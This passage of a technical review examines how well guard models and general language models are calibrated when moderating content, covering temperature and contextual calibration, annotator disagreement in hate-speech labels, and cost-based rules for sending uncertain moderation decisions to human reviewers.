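Every average error is above 0.10, a level that Liu and colleagues call poor. The error also varies widely between datasets. WildGuard's error on prompts ranges from 0.044 to 0.338.

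Liu and colleagues conclude that guard models tend to be overconfident, but this holds for six of the nine they tested. Their appendix lists both Aegis guards and MD-Judge as exceptions. Most verdicts from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence above 90%.

When a guard's confidence is nearly always close to 1, its calibration error is close to its share of wrong answers. Much of the table therefore reflects how often the guards were wrong, rather than a separate fault in their probabilities.

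However, overconfidence can't explain most of WildGuard's ECE of 0.349 on disguised prompts. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 92.8%, so at most 13.4% of its verdicts were wrong. Since confidence can't exceed 1, overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the error rate. If the F1 and ECE figures are both right, at least 0.215 of the ECE comes from verdicts that were right more often than their confidence implied. Lowering WildGuard's confidence on such prompts would make this part of the error worse.

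Two small experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest why a guard's confidence can mislead. In the first, they gave the guards a blank prompt, then one containing only the word "unsafe". Llama Guard's probability of "safe" fell from 75.5% to 18.2%, although the word alone is not a harmful request. In the second, they had the guards classify blank replies to safe and unsafe prompts. Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 62.9% after safe prompts and 16.4% after unsafe ones, so it was partly classifying the prompt.

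Newer guards have the same weakness. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) attached the same safe reply to a safe prompt and then to an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompt, the share of replies flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and by 31 for WildGuard. It hardly changed for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate templates for judging prompts and replies.

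### What temperature scaling changes

Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant $T$, called the temperature, as Kadavath and colleagues did with a value of 2.5. For a guard with two verdicts,

$$P_T(\text{unsafe}) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}}}{T}\right)$$

A temperature above 1 pulls every probability towards 0.5. The operator picks the $T$ that gives the correct labels of a set of marked texts the highest probability. Here is an invented example with $T = 4$:

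| Text | Verdict | Correct? | Logit margin | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unsafe | yes | 6 | 0.998 | 0.818 |
| 2 | unsafe | no | 4 | 0.982 | 0.731 |
| 3 | safe | yes | −2 | 0.881 | 0.622 |

Temperature scaling lowers the average confidence from 0.95 to 0.72, much closer to the accuracy of 0.67. But the wrong verdict still has a higher confidence than one of the right ones, so the AUROC stays at 0.5. The verdicts don't change either, because dividing a margin by a positive number can't change its sign. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) likewise points out that temperature scaling can't stop guards from changing their verdict when someone rewords a text.

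Liu and colleagues fitted each guard's temperature on one dataset, XSTest, and applied it to the others. On replies, the average calibration error fell for eight of the nine guards, but by no more than 0.033. It rose for MD-Judge, one of the guards that had not been overconfident. On disguised prompts, the average error across guards fell only from 0.540 to 0.521. If the guards were wrong about most of these prompts, no temperature could have helped much, because confidence can't go below 0.5.

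### Contextual calibration moves the threshold

Contextual calibration needs no labelled texts. The operator gives the guard model a blank input, records the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe", and divides the model's later probability for each verdict by the recorded one. This is meant to remove any bias towards one verdict that is present even without a text to classify.

For prompts, this method lowered the average calibration error of five of the six guards. On disguised prompts, it lowered the average across guards from 0.540 to 0.433. For replies, it worsened the calibration of seven of the nine guards. Liu and colleagues recommend it for prompts when no labeled texts are available.

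That recommendation needs a caution because, unlike temperature scaling, the method changes verdicts. After the division, a guard flags any text whose original $P(\text{unsafe})$ is higher than that of the blank input. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 0.5% probability of being unsafe, so its threshold drops from 50% to 0.5% and it flags far more. On two datasets that contain only harmful prompts, its calibration error fell almost to zero. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, where 69% of the prompts are safe, the error rose from 0.338 to 0.587.

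Aegis Defensive gives a blank prompt a 71% probability of being unsafe, so the method makes it flag fewer prompts. Its results moved the opposite way, with error halving on OpenAI's dataset and growing on both of the all-harmful datasets. The average improvement therefore depends partly on how many harmful prompts the test sets contain. In ordinary traffic, where most prompts are harmless, a threshold of 0.5% could cause many of them to be flagged.

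### Newer guards

Newer guard models are not consistently better calibrated. Lek and colleagues compared thirteen models on seven datasets and found an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.095 for Llama Guard 3, 0.127 for its successor Llama Guard 4, and 0.138 for the largest Qwen3Guard. Yet Qwen3Guard was the best of the thirteen at ranking unsafe texts above safe ones.

The paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, had the lowest calibration error, 0.088. It hides parts of the text and measures how well it can reconstruct them, first assuming the text is safe and then assuming it is unsafe, instead of predicting a label from the text. Its calibration is clearly better than Qwen3Guard's but only slightly better than that of Llama Guard 3, which classifies less accurately.

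*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 99.8% of the scores from one guard that reasons in writing before its verdict were zero or one, presumably because the reasoning had already settled the verdict. With so few scores in between, limiting false alarms to 1% of harmless inputs left the guard with only about a tenth of its recall. A guard that output only a label had an ECE of 0.043, and scaling its scores with a single temperature reduced this to 0.015.

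### General models and guards on the same texts

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) compared ordinary language models with guard models on the same texts. Hu took about 200 texts, half of them harmful, from each of seven safety datasets and asked six open models to answer (A) to flag a text or (B) to leave it.

| Model | Harmless texts flagged | Harmful texts missed | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
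|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 8% | 0.368 | 0.118 |
| Mistral 7B | 40% | 10% | 0.198 | 0.035 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27% | 8% | 0.169 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 19% | 9% | 0.125 | 0.038 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15% | 26% | 0.194 | 0.051 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 10% | 54% | 0.125 | 0.048 |

Llama flagged almost everything, including a statement that coming out to one's parents was hard but freeing. OLMo failed to flag a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini made fewer errors but also tended to flag too little, with 10% false alarms and 19% misses.

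All six open models were overconfident, with fitted temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0. Temperature scaling reduced their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, a far larger improvement than Liu and colleagues found. This is probably because Hu fitted each temperature on half of the texts and tested it on the other half, so the fitting and test texts came from the same datasets. An operator who fits the temperature on one kind of text and applies it to another can expect the smaller benefit that Liu and colleagues found.

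A model can have low calibration error and still be a poor moderator. OLMo ties for the lowest calibration error in the table, but it misses more than half of the harmful texts. Even in the more confident half of its verdicts, 25% were wrong, compared with 8% for Gemma. For all six models, stated confidence was better calibrated than label probability but worse at ranking their wrong verdicts below their correct ones. Zhang and colleagues found the same for GPT-3.5 on Latent Hatred.

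Whether a model errs toward false alarms or misses depends on the prompt as well as the model. Hu swapped the two answer letters, so that (A) meant not flagging the text, for four models on three datasets. On a set of moral judgments, OLMo's false alarms rose from 3% to 73% and its misses fell from 80% to 2%. Hu emphasizes the four cases in which the direction of the errors reversed, none of which involved Llama. But Llama's false alarms also fell, from 97% to 33% on XSTest, so its tendency to choose the letter A explains some of them.

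A similar lean towards flagging may have contributed to the Llama 3 models' below-chance label probabilities on DHate.

Hu ran four guards on the same texts, leaving out the moral judgments, which guards are not designed to make.

| Model | Harmless texts flagged | Harmful texts missed | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six general models, average | 33% | 18% | 0.205 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% | 35% | 0.155 |
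| WildGuard 7B | 13% | 11% | 0.092 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 4% | 50% | 0.178 |
| Aegis 7B | 19% | 17% | 0.076 |

The guards raise fewer false alarms and are better calibrated than the average general model, but two of them miss far more harmful texts. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of its misses are texts it was never meant to flag. WildGuard and Aegis were trained on data that overlaps with some of the test datasets, which gives them an advantage. On datasets without known overlap, the guards' ECE averages 0.13.

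The average for general models is also a weak standard, since Llama accounts for much of it. Without Llama, their average false-alarm rate falls to about 23%. Qwen2.5 32B, which is much larger than any of the guards, has an average ECE of about 0.14 on these six datasets. This is roughly the same as the guards' average, so a model can reach comparable calibration without special training.

### Adding a network that reads the hidden states

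If output confidence ranks errors poorly, a predictor with more information might do better. *ProbPlug* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added a small network to Qwen3-8B without changing the model. The network reads the hidden state of the model's final generated token, normally "Yes" or "No", at every layer. It uses an attention mechanism to learn how much weight to give each layer, and outputs the probability that the answer is correct.

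Wang and colleagues trained ProbPlug on a dataset of spam and ordinary text messages, then tested it on that dataset and, without retraining, on four others. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which averages a ranking's precision over all levels of recall. The probe is the same type of classifier as Azaria and Mitchell's.

| Task | Label probability | Probe | ProbPlug |
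|---|---|---|---|
| Spam (training task) | 0.920 | 0.959 | 0.976 |
| Sentiment, SST-2 | 0.953 | 0.969 | 0.974 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.971 | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| Toxic comments | 0.724 | 0.708 | 0.732 |
| Civil Comments | 0.552 | 0.565 | 0.580 |

ProbPlug beats label probability on all five tasks, but its lead in AUPRC is only 0.008 on toxic comments and 0.029 on Civil Comments, the other toxicity dataset. It also did best on a sixth task, recognising four emotions in recorded speech. For that task, the researchers trained it on an audio model and measured accuracy and F1 instead of AUPRC.

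These results are limited evidence about predicting errors. ProbPlug learns to predict $C$, but the AUPRCs seem to measure how well it predicts $Y$, such as whether a comment is toxic. The comparison also lacks a small classifier trained on the output probabilities with the same marked answers. The paper reports calibration only for ProbPlug and the probe, with average ECEs of 0.081 and 0.098, so we don't know whether ProbPlug is better calibrated than a label probability with a fitted temperature. ProbPlug's small lead on toxicity would not by itself justify the extra access it requires.

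### Judging a guard from outside

An operator can instead use another model to predict whether a guard's verdicts are correct. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026), a Microsoft study, tested this on three guards and thirteen datasets. The second model received only the text and the guard's verdict. For each test, the researchers trained it on twelve datasets and applied it to the remaining one, much as an operator would apply it to unfamiliar traffic.

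A fine-tuned version of the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 was the best of the predictors that output probabilities. Before temperature scaling, its scores had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.78 and calibration errors of 0.21 to 0.23, so they were useful for ranking verdicts but not for estimating how many were wrong.

GPT-5.4 labeled verdicts only as right or wrong, without giving probabilities, but it was more accurate than Phi-4. One weak guard was right only 58% of the time. Given ten worked examples, GPT-5.4 judged 84% of that guard's verdicts correctly, compared with 73% for Phi-4. Reversing every verdict GPT-5.4 rejected would raise the guard's accuracy to 84%, so GPT-5.4 succeeded largely by being a better moderator than the guard. Faulkner and colleagues treated all three guards as closed systems and never used their verdict probabilities, so their experiment can't show whether an outside model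 predicts a guard's errors better than the guard's own confidence does.

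## What counts as correct when people disagree about hate speech

The calibration errors and AUROCs of guard models depend on the reference label $Y$. For hate speech, that label often comes from a majority vote among a few annotators who disagreed. Different annotators could have chosen the other label, and the same model answer would then count as incorrect instead of correct.

### A corpus that keeps every rating

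The Measuring Hate Speech corpus is useful for studying this problem because it includes every annotator's rating as well as a combined score. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) describes the corpus, which contains 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. The researchers recruited 11,143 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and each person rated 26 comments. Hate speech is rare in a random sample, so the researchers favoured comments that their classifiers scored as either hateful or supportive towards an identity group. The corpus may therefore have a different share of disputed comments than a real platform.

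*The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) reports annotators' answers to ten questions about each comment, on matters such as insult, dehumanization and violence. One question asked directly whether the comment was hate speech. Agreement was generally below 0.5, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, but it was higher on the direct question than on the other nine.

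Kennedy and colleagues combined the ten answers with a Rasch model, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of students together. For comment $n$, question $i$, annotator $j$ and rating $k$,

$$\log\frac{p_{nijk}}{p_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

The left side is the log-odds that the annotator picks rating $k$ rather than the next lower one. It rises with the comment's hatefulness $\theta_n$. It falls with $\delta_i$, which is higher for questions about extreme content such as genocide, and with $\tau_k$, which is higher for ratings that annotators rarely reach. Annotators with a high "severity" $\alpha_j$ need more evidence before they rate a comment as hateful.

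On a yes/no question with $\delta_i = \tau_k = 0$, an annotator with $\alpha_j = -1$ answers "yes" for a comment with $\theta_n = 1$ 88% of the time, and one with $\alpha_j = 1$ does so 50% of the time. They will often disagree, although both apply their own standard consistently. Kennedy and colleagues therefore argue that each annotator needs to be self-consistent but need not agree with the others.

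The model also helps identify careless annotators, whose answers are too random or too uniform. After this and other quality checks, Sachdeva and colleagues kept 8,472 annotators and 39,565 comments. Hugging Face's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech* lists 135,556 ratings in the public version, an average of 3.4 per comment.

### Two texts with the same label

In this invented example, five annotators judge each of two texts, and a model calls both hateful.

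| Text | Annotators who say "hateful" | Majority label | Model's confidence in "hateful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | hateful | 1.00 |
| B | 3 of 5 | hateful | 0.60 |

Both answers are correct when judged against the majority label. Suppose a test set contains many texts like B. The model is right on all of them but reports a confidence of 60%, so its calibration error on them is 0.40, even though its confidence exactly matches the share of annotators who agree with it.

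The Brier score, an average of squared errors, depends on the reference in the same way. For text B:

| Confidence in "hateful" | Brier score against the majority label | Average Brier score against the five votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.40 |

Lower scores are better, so complete certainty scores best against the majority label, while 60% confidence scores best against the individual votes. An operator who fits a temperature to majority labels may therefore make the model's confidence a worse estimate of how many people would agree.

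### How a new panel changes the result

Suppose that 60% of all potential annotators would call text B hateful. The chance that a new panel of five has a majority for "hateful" is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.6^k\, 0.4^{5-k} = 0.683$$

So about 32% of new panels would choose "not hateful" and count the model's unchanged answer as an error. In practice, nobody knows the true share. If every share was equally likely before the vote, a new panel has a 39% chance of reversing the label for text B and a 6% chance for text A.

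These reversals limit the AUROC that any correctness predictor can reach. In an invented set of 1,000 texts, 500 are clear to everyone and 500 are like text B. The model gets 50 of the clear texts wrong. On the divided texts, it always gives the answer that 60% of people prefer. An ideal predictor has all of this information, but not who will be on the panel.

| Texts | Ideal score | Marked right | Marked wrong |
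|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, model right | 1.00 | 450 | 0 |
| Divided | 0.68 | 341 | 159 |
| Clear, model wrong | 0.00 | 0 | 50 |

The ideal predictor can't separate the 341 from the 159, so those pairs count as ties:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{450 \times 209 + 341 \times 50 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 341 \times 159}{791 \times 209} = 0.836$$

No predictor can do better on average, whether it uses hidden states or outputs. Panels of 25 people would raise the limit only to about 0.85. There would be fewer reversals, but they would be just as unpredictable. This is another reason to doubt the AUROC of 1.000 that Sam and colleagues reported for the 70B Llama model on hate speech, unless almost none of their test labels could have been reversed.

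Unreliable labels also make two predictors look more alike. Suppose that a share $a$ of the answers marked right should be marked wrong, that a share $b$ of those marked wrong should be marked right, and that these mistakes are unrelated to the predictor's score. Then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - a - b)\left(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.20$, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.84 would have a measured AUROC of 0.755, and a label probability with a true AUROC of 0.80 would have a measured AUROC of 0.725. The gap shrinks from 0.04 to 0.03, so researchers need more test texts to detect it.

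Labels in the real corpus can be this fragile. *Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) used 3,000 of its comments, each with one to five votes on the direct question. The vote was tied on 379 of them (13%), and Wang and Li chose those labels at random. Even an ideal classifier would get at least half of the ties wrong on average, which limits its expected accuracy to 93.7%. About a quarter of the comments were labeled by only one person.

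### Disagreement and the risk of a costly decision

Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested whether a model's confidence is low on the comments that divide people. The test used 142,658 comments from Civil Comments, a dataset that gives the share of raters who called each comment toxic. The model was a cheap commercial service that returns probabilities directly. Yadav asked it ten yes/no questions about each comment: one about whether it was toxic, six about specific kinds of toxicity, such as threats or insults, and three about other features, such as sarcasm.

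Yadav compared how well two measures of uncertainty identified the quarter of comments on which raters disagreed most. Native uncertainty is $1 - |2p - 1|$, where $p$ is the probability of "toxic", so it is highest at $p = 0.5$. Sub-question spread is the average entropy of the six answers about kinds of toxicity, so it is high when several of those answers are close to 50%. Native uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than chance, while sub-question spread reached 0.75. The confidence of a simple classifier based on word counts, trained on this dataset's majority labels, reached 0.70.

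Poor calibration probably explains much of this failure. When the model gave a 97% probability of toxicity, on average only 49% of raters agreed. The most disputed comments therefore tended to have probabilities near 100% instead of 50%. Yadav's comparison used the raw probabilities, and recalibrating them might make disputed comments much easier to find.

Yadav then asked which comments an operator should send to a human reviewer to reduce the expected penalty. The main test assigned a penalty of 5 to leaving up a toxic comment, 1 to removing a harmless one, and 0.5 to a human review. If a share $h$ of raters called the comment toxic, the expected penalty is $5h$ for leaving it up and $1 - h$ for removing it.

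| Share of raters who say "toxic" | Cost of leaving | Cost of removing | Saving from review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 1/2 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

With these costs, human review saves the most when only one rater in six calls the comment toxic. When raters split evenly, removing the comment costs no more than having a person review it.

Native uncertainty did better than the spread on this test, reversing their earlier order. Averaged over different amounts of review, the cost score (lower is better) was 0.504 for native uncertainty, 0.542 for the spread and 0.546 for choosing comments at random. Perfect knowledge of the raters' views would have given 0.417. Yadav attributes the success of native uncertainty to a coincidence. A raw probability of 0.5 corresponded to about 24% of raters, which is near the one-in-six point where review is most useful. Ranking comments by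 how far their recalibrated probability was from that point worked equally well, without relying on the coincidence.

The result about disagreement did not carry over to hate speech. On 7,599 comments from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, the sub-question spread predicted which comments were disputed barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.52. Yadav suggests that the six toxicity questions don't match the reasons people disagree about hate speech. An operator would therefore need to test any set of sub-questions on ratings from their own platform.

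### Which signals predict disagreement about hate speech

*Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) compared seven signals on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus itself. The task was again to identify the quarter of comments with the most disagreement. The study used 200 comments to train one of the predictors, 200 to choose thresholds and 1,000 to test.

They ran GPT-5.4-Nano five times on each comment, with a different priority each time: preventing harm, cultural context, community norms, free expression or the law. In each run, the model voted to keep or remove the comment and justified its vote in writing. They used a separate model to turn the justifications into vectors and measure how similar they were. Their method sorts comments into four groups, according to whether at least four of the five votes agreed and whether the justifications were similar.

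| Signal | AUROC for high disagreement |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.61 |
| Agreement across ten samples | 0.64 |
| Split in the five votes | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy across ten samples | 0.67 |
| Differences between the justifications | 0.68 |
| Votes and justifications combined into four groups | 0.72 |
| Classifier trained on 200 comments | 0.73 |

Human disagreement was highest, at 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, when the runs produced similar justifications but different votes. Wawer and Chudziak see this pattern as a possible sign of a conflict over values. However, human disagreement was almost as high (0.73) when both the votes and the justifications differed, so knowing that the justifications were similar adds only a little to knowing that the votes were split.

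The combined method lost its advantage over the justifications alone when all five runs used the same prompt instead of prompts with different priorities. With different priorities, the advantage also appeared on Claude 4.5 Sonnet and MiniMax M3. But fewer than four of the five runs agreed on 762 of the 1,000 test comments, so sending all of those to a person would leave the model only 238 to decide.

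All seven signals use only the model's text. The study doesn't test label probabilities or hidden states, so it leaves open whether internal signals predict disagreement better.

Measured disagreement is also noisy when a comment has few ratings. If 60% of people would call a comment hateful, two randomly chosen annotators will agree 52% of the time, making the comment look undisputed. Five annotators will all agree only 9% of the time. This noise limits the AUROC for predicting disagreement, as it does for predicting correctness.

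### Single labels compared with probabilities

Wang and Li also asked three models to write out probabilities for "yes", "no" and "unclear" on the direct hate speech question. They used the 2,974 comments for which every model gave a valid reply. For the 2,235 comments with at least two votes, they measured the distance between each model's output and the distribution of votes, where 0 means identical. They did this once with the full probabilities and once with only the most probable label.

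| Model | Distance, probabilities | Distance, single label | Comments with a top probability of at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.268 | 0.293 | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.178 | 0.232 | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.280 | 0.332 | 52% |

The probabilities were closer to the votes for all three models. The improvement was smallest for Luna, whose probabilities were usually so extreme that they differed little from a single label.

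This doesn't prove that the models' probabilities distinguished the comments that divided people from those that didn't. A single label is very far from the annotators' labels when they all disagree with it, so a model could reduce its average distance by being equally uncertain about every comment. Wang and Li's evidence is stronger on a dataset of news sentences. Among both the sentences a model labelled as factual and those it labelled as opinion, the share of annotators who agreed with the label generally rose with the model's probability. On hate speech, annotators agreed most where the models were most certain, but the pattern was inconsistent at lower levels of certainty.

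The study's main question was whether probabilities improve statistical estimates, such as the difference in hate speech between Twitter and Reddit. After a correction based on 300 comments labelled by people, using probabilities instead of single labels reduced the error by 0.6% to 3.1% on this corpus. The gain is small, but storing the probabilities requires almost no extra resources.

### Scoring a model against individual annotators

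Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, compare a model with each annotator separately. If the model gives label $y'$ a probability $p(y')$, its mismatch with an annotator who chose $y$ is

$$\text{mismatch}(y) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|}\left[(1 - p(y))^2 + \sum_{y' \neq y} p(y')^2\right]$$

where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible labels. On text B, a model with 60% confidence in "hateful" has a mismatch of 0.16 with each of the three annotators who said "hateful" and 0.36 with each of the other two. Nobody has to decide which side is right.

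Lai and colleagues also count "ghost predictions", in which a model predicts a label that no annotator chose. "Not hateful" would be a ghost prediction on text A, but neither label would be on text B, because annotators chose both. With two labels, the measure therefore counts only predictions that contradict a unanimous panel. It also depends on the panel's size, since a larger panel is more likely to include someone who agrees with the model. Ghost predictions were rarest on a dataset with about 32 annotators per text.

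The researchers tested four Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on four datasets. From the Measuring Hate Speech corpus they used only the question about violence, on which annotators were unanimous for 36% of comments. Across the datasets, larger models tended to be more confident in their ghost predictions than smaller ones. This is a problem for an operator who relies on output confidence, because ghost predictions are the errors that people dispute least.

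The "ghost annotator" consists of the three quartiles of the model's mismatch scores on its ghost predictions. Lai and colleagues compare these with each human annotator's quartiles. The quartiles don't show which texts produced the mismatches, so two people who object to completely different comments can have the same profile. A close match is therefore weak evidence that a model shares someone's views. The paper's findings about demographic groups come from one of the other datasets, which covers offensive comments.

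### One label, a distribution or a label for each group

Researchers can keep a single label based on a written policy, predict the distribution of annotators' labels, or score the model separately against each annotator group's labels. The choice depends largely on whether the model is meant to apply a rule or predict how people will react.

A policy label suits a platform that has to decide whether to remove a comment, because the comment's author can reasonably expect the platform to apply a published rule rather than take a poll. Researchers call it prescriptive annotation when annotators apply a rule, and descriptive annotation when they give their own views. Under the prescriptive approach, a label is correct if it follows the rule, which an appeal can check. A split vote means that someone misapplied the rule or that the rule is unclear, and the platform can correct either problem.

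The drawback of policy labels is that trained reviewers must produce them, and a majority vote among crowd workers is not a substitute. The direct question in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus included a definition of hate speech and specified that a slur counts even if its target does not belong to the group the slur refers to, but annotators still disagreed. Even a reliable policy label does not show how many people would object to the decision, and Kennedy and colleagues point out that raters can agree with one another on a biased judgment.

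If the goal is to predict the distribution of annotators' labels, a correctness predictor estimates the share of annotators who would agree with the model's answer. The right confidence for text B is then 60%. This is the best standard for testing calibration because it does not reward false certainty about texts that divide people. It also lets a platform choose a threshold, such as removing a comment when a third of readers would call it hateful.

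But measuring that share takes many ratings. If the true share is 60%, an estimate from five votes is typically off by 22 percentage points, and one from fifty votes by 7. The estimate also describes only the people who took part, and more than 80% of the annotators in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus identified as White. Careless answers also count as disagreement unless someone removes them. The corpus's quality checks excluded about a quarter of the annotators, and stricter or looser checks would have produced different shares.

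In any pooled vote, a large group can outvote a small one, even when the comment attacks the small group. A model could therefore match the overall distribution well and still be repeatedly wrong by the standards of the people it is supposed to protect. Scoring the model against each group separately addresses this problem.

Few datasets have enough ratings to compute separate scores for each group. If a group supplies 10% of the annotators and each comment has three ratings, only about 27% of comments have even one rating from that group. Its members also disagree with one another, so one person's rating can't represent the group's view. When two groups reach opposite conclusions about a comment, separate scores reveal the conflict, but the platform still needs a policy on whose judgment decides.

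## Sending doubtful moderation decisions to people

Large platforms are giving more moderation to AI and keeping fewer people to catch its mistakes. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use AI for more of its enforcement and rely less on outside review companies. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Meta wants AI to do over 90% of the review for some formats by the end of the year. In November, Meta employees told the *Guardian* that the new systems often miss nuance and remove posts they shouldn't, as Dupré reported in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026). Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people.

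Under the plan in Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people still make the decisions with the highest stakes, such as the final ruling on an appeal against a disabled account. Another reason to involve a person is a high chance that the model is wrong. A simple rule based on the expected harm of an error takes both the stakes and the chance of error into account.

### When a review is worth its cost

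Let $s$ be the predicted probability that the model's answer is right, $c_{\text{err}}$ the cost of an error that nobody catches, and $c_{\text{rev}}$ the cost of a review. If the model decides alone, the expected cost is $(1 - s)\,c_{\text{err}}$. If a reviewer who is always right decides instead, the cost is $c_{\text{rev}}$. The model should therefore decide alone when

$$s \geq 1 - \frac{c_{\text{rev}}}{c_{\text{err}}}$$

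*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) reports that professional reviewers cost $974 for 1,500 short videos, or about $0.65 each. If an uncaught error costs $6.50 in complaints and lost users, the threshold is 1 − 0.65/6.50, or 0.90. If wrongly disabling an account costs $65, the threshold for that decision is 0.99.

Here is an invented set of 10,000 posts in four groups, with a review cost of $0.65 and an error cost of $6.50:

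| Posts | Chance that the model is right | Errors | Cost if the model decides | Cost if people review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 0.98 | 120 | $780 | $3,900 |
| 2,500 | 0.92 | 200 | $1,300 | $1,625 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 200 | $1,300 | $650 |
| 500 | 0.55 | 225 | $1,463 | $325 |

The model should decide the first two groups and people should decide the last two, which would cost $3,055 in total. Leaving everything to the model would cost $4,843, and having people review everything would cost $6,500.

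The rule needs calibrated scores. The next table shows the results of applying the same threshold of 0.90 to two distorted versions of the scores. The overconfident version doubles every score's log-odds, and the underconfident version halves them.

| Scores | Values for the four groups | Posts reviewed | Uncaught errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.98, 0.92, 0.80, 0.55 | 1,500 | 320 | $3,055 |
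| Overconfident | 1.00, 0.99, 0.94, 0.60 | 500 | 520 | $3,705 |
| Underconfident | 0.88, 0.77, 0.67, 0.53 | 10,000 | 0 | $6,500 |

All three versions rank the posts in the same order, so they have the same AUROC. With the overconfident scores, the operator would expect about 80 uncaught errors but get 520. With the underconfident scores, the operator would review every post and spend more than by reviewing none.

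Temperature scaling would correct both distortions. The operator could also try several thresholds on posts whose correct labels are known and keep the cheapest, without using the formula. For the overconfident scores, any threshold between 0.95 and 0.99 brings the cost back to $3,055. Either method has to use the operator's own traffic, because the calibration of guard models varies so much between datasets.

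Reviewers also make mistakes, and if a reviewer is wrong with probability $e$, the threshold falls to $1 - c_{\text{rev}}/c_{\text{err}} - e$. The precision and recall that Levi and colleagues report for people imply that they misjudged about 41 of the 1,500 videos, or nearly 3%, which would lower the threshold from 0.90 to 0.87. Annotators often disagree about hate speech, so one reviewer's verdict is less conclusive there. The value of $c_{\text{rev}}$ should also include harm to the reviewer. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, list sparing people from the worst content as a possible benefit of Meta's plan.

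### A fixed number of reviews

Many operators have a fixed team of reviewers instead of paying per review. The threshold then depends on how many posts the team has time to review, so only the ranking of the posts matters.

In *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested two ways of ranking comments for review. The common practice was to send moderators the comments with the highest toxicity score $p$. The alternative was to send those with the highest $p(1 - p)$, which peaks at $p = 0.5$, where the classifier is least certain. They trained BERT-based classifiers on discussion comments from Wikipedia, then tested them on other Wikipedia comments and on a million comments from news sites. They varied the review capacity from 0.1% to 20% of all comments and simulated moderators who were never wrong.

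If moderators review a share $\alpha$ of the comments, and the model had a share $\text{RE}$ of those wrong, then

$$\text{accuracy after review} = \text{accuracy before} + \alpha \times \text{RE}$$

Suppose a model classifies 92% of comments correctly. If moderators review 10% of the comments and correct the 40% of those that the model got wrong, accuracy rises to 96%.

The combined system performed better when moderators received the comments the classifier was most uncertain about, rather than those it scored as most toxic. On the Wikipedia comments, this change in ranking improved the combined AUROC for detecting toxicity more than any change of model did, at every review capacity. Kivlichan and colleagues report gains of more than 30 percentage points in $\text{RE}$ and about 0.01 in AUROC. This is probably because a classifier is usually right about the comments it scores as most toxic,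 so a moderator who reads them mostly confirms its classifications.

At high review capacities, however, ranking by toxicity found more errors per review than ranking by uncertainty. Kivlichan and colleagues attribute this to false alarms, which were more common than misses. On the news comments, only about 2.5% of which were toxic, ranking by toxicity overtook ranking by uncertainty at a lower capacity. Even there, ranking by uncertainty still gave a higher combined AUROC.

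The uncertainty ranking treats a missed toxic comment and a wrongly removed harmless one as equally bad. If a miss is five times as bad, as in Yadav's test, the most useful comments to review have a fairly low probability of being toxic, not a probability of 0.5. A platform that requires human approval for every removal must also send moderators the comments it expects to remove. For such cases, Kivlichan and colleagues suggest reviewing a mixture of uncertain and highly toxic comments.

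### Predicting errors from many features of the output

*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) combines many numbers to estimate whether a moderation model's answer is right, whereas the 2021 study used a single number from each classifier. Answers with low scores go to a person. Most of the researchers work at Zefr, a company that checks whether online videos are suitable to appear beside advertisements.

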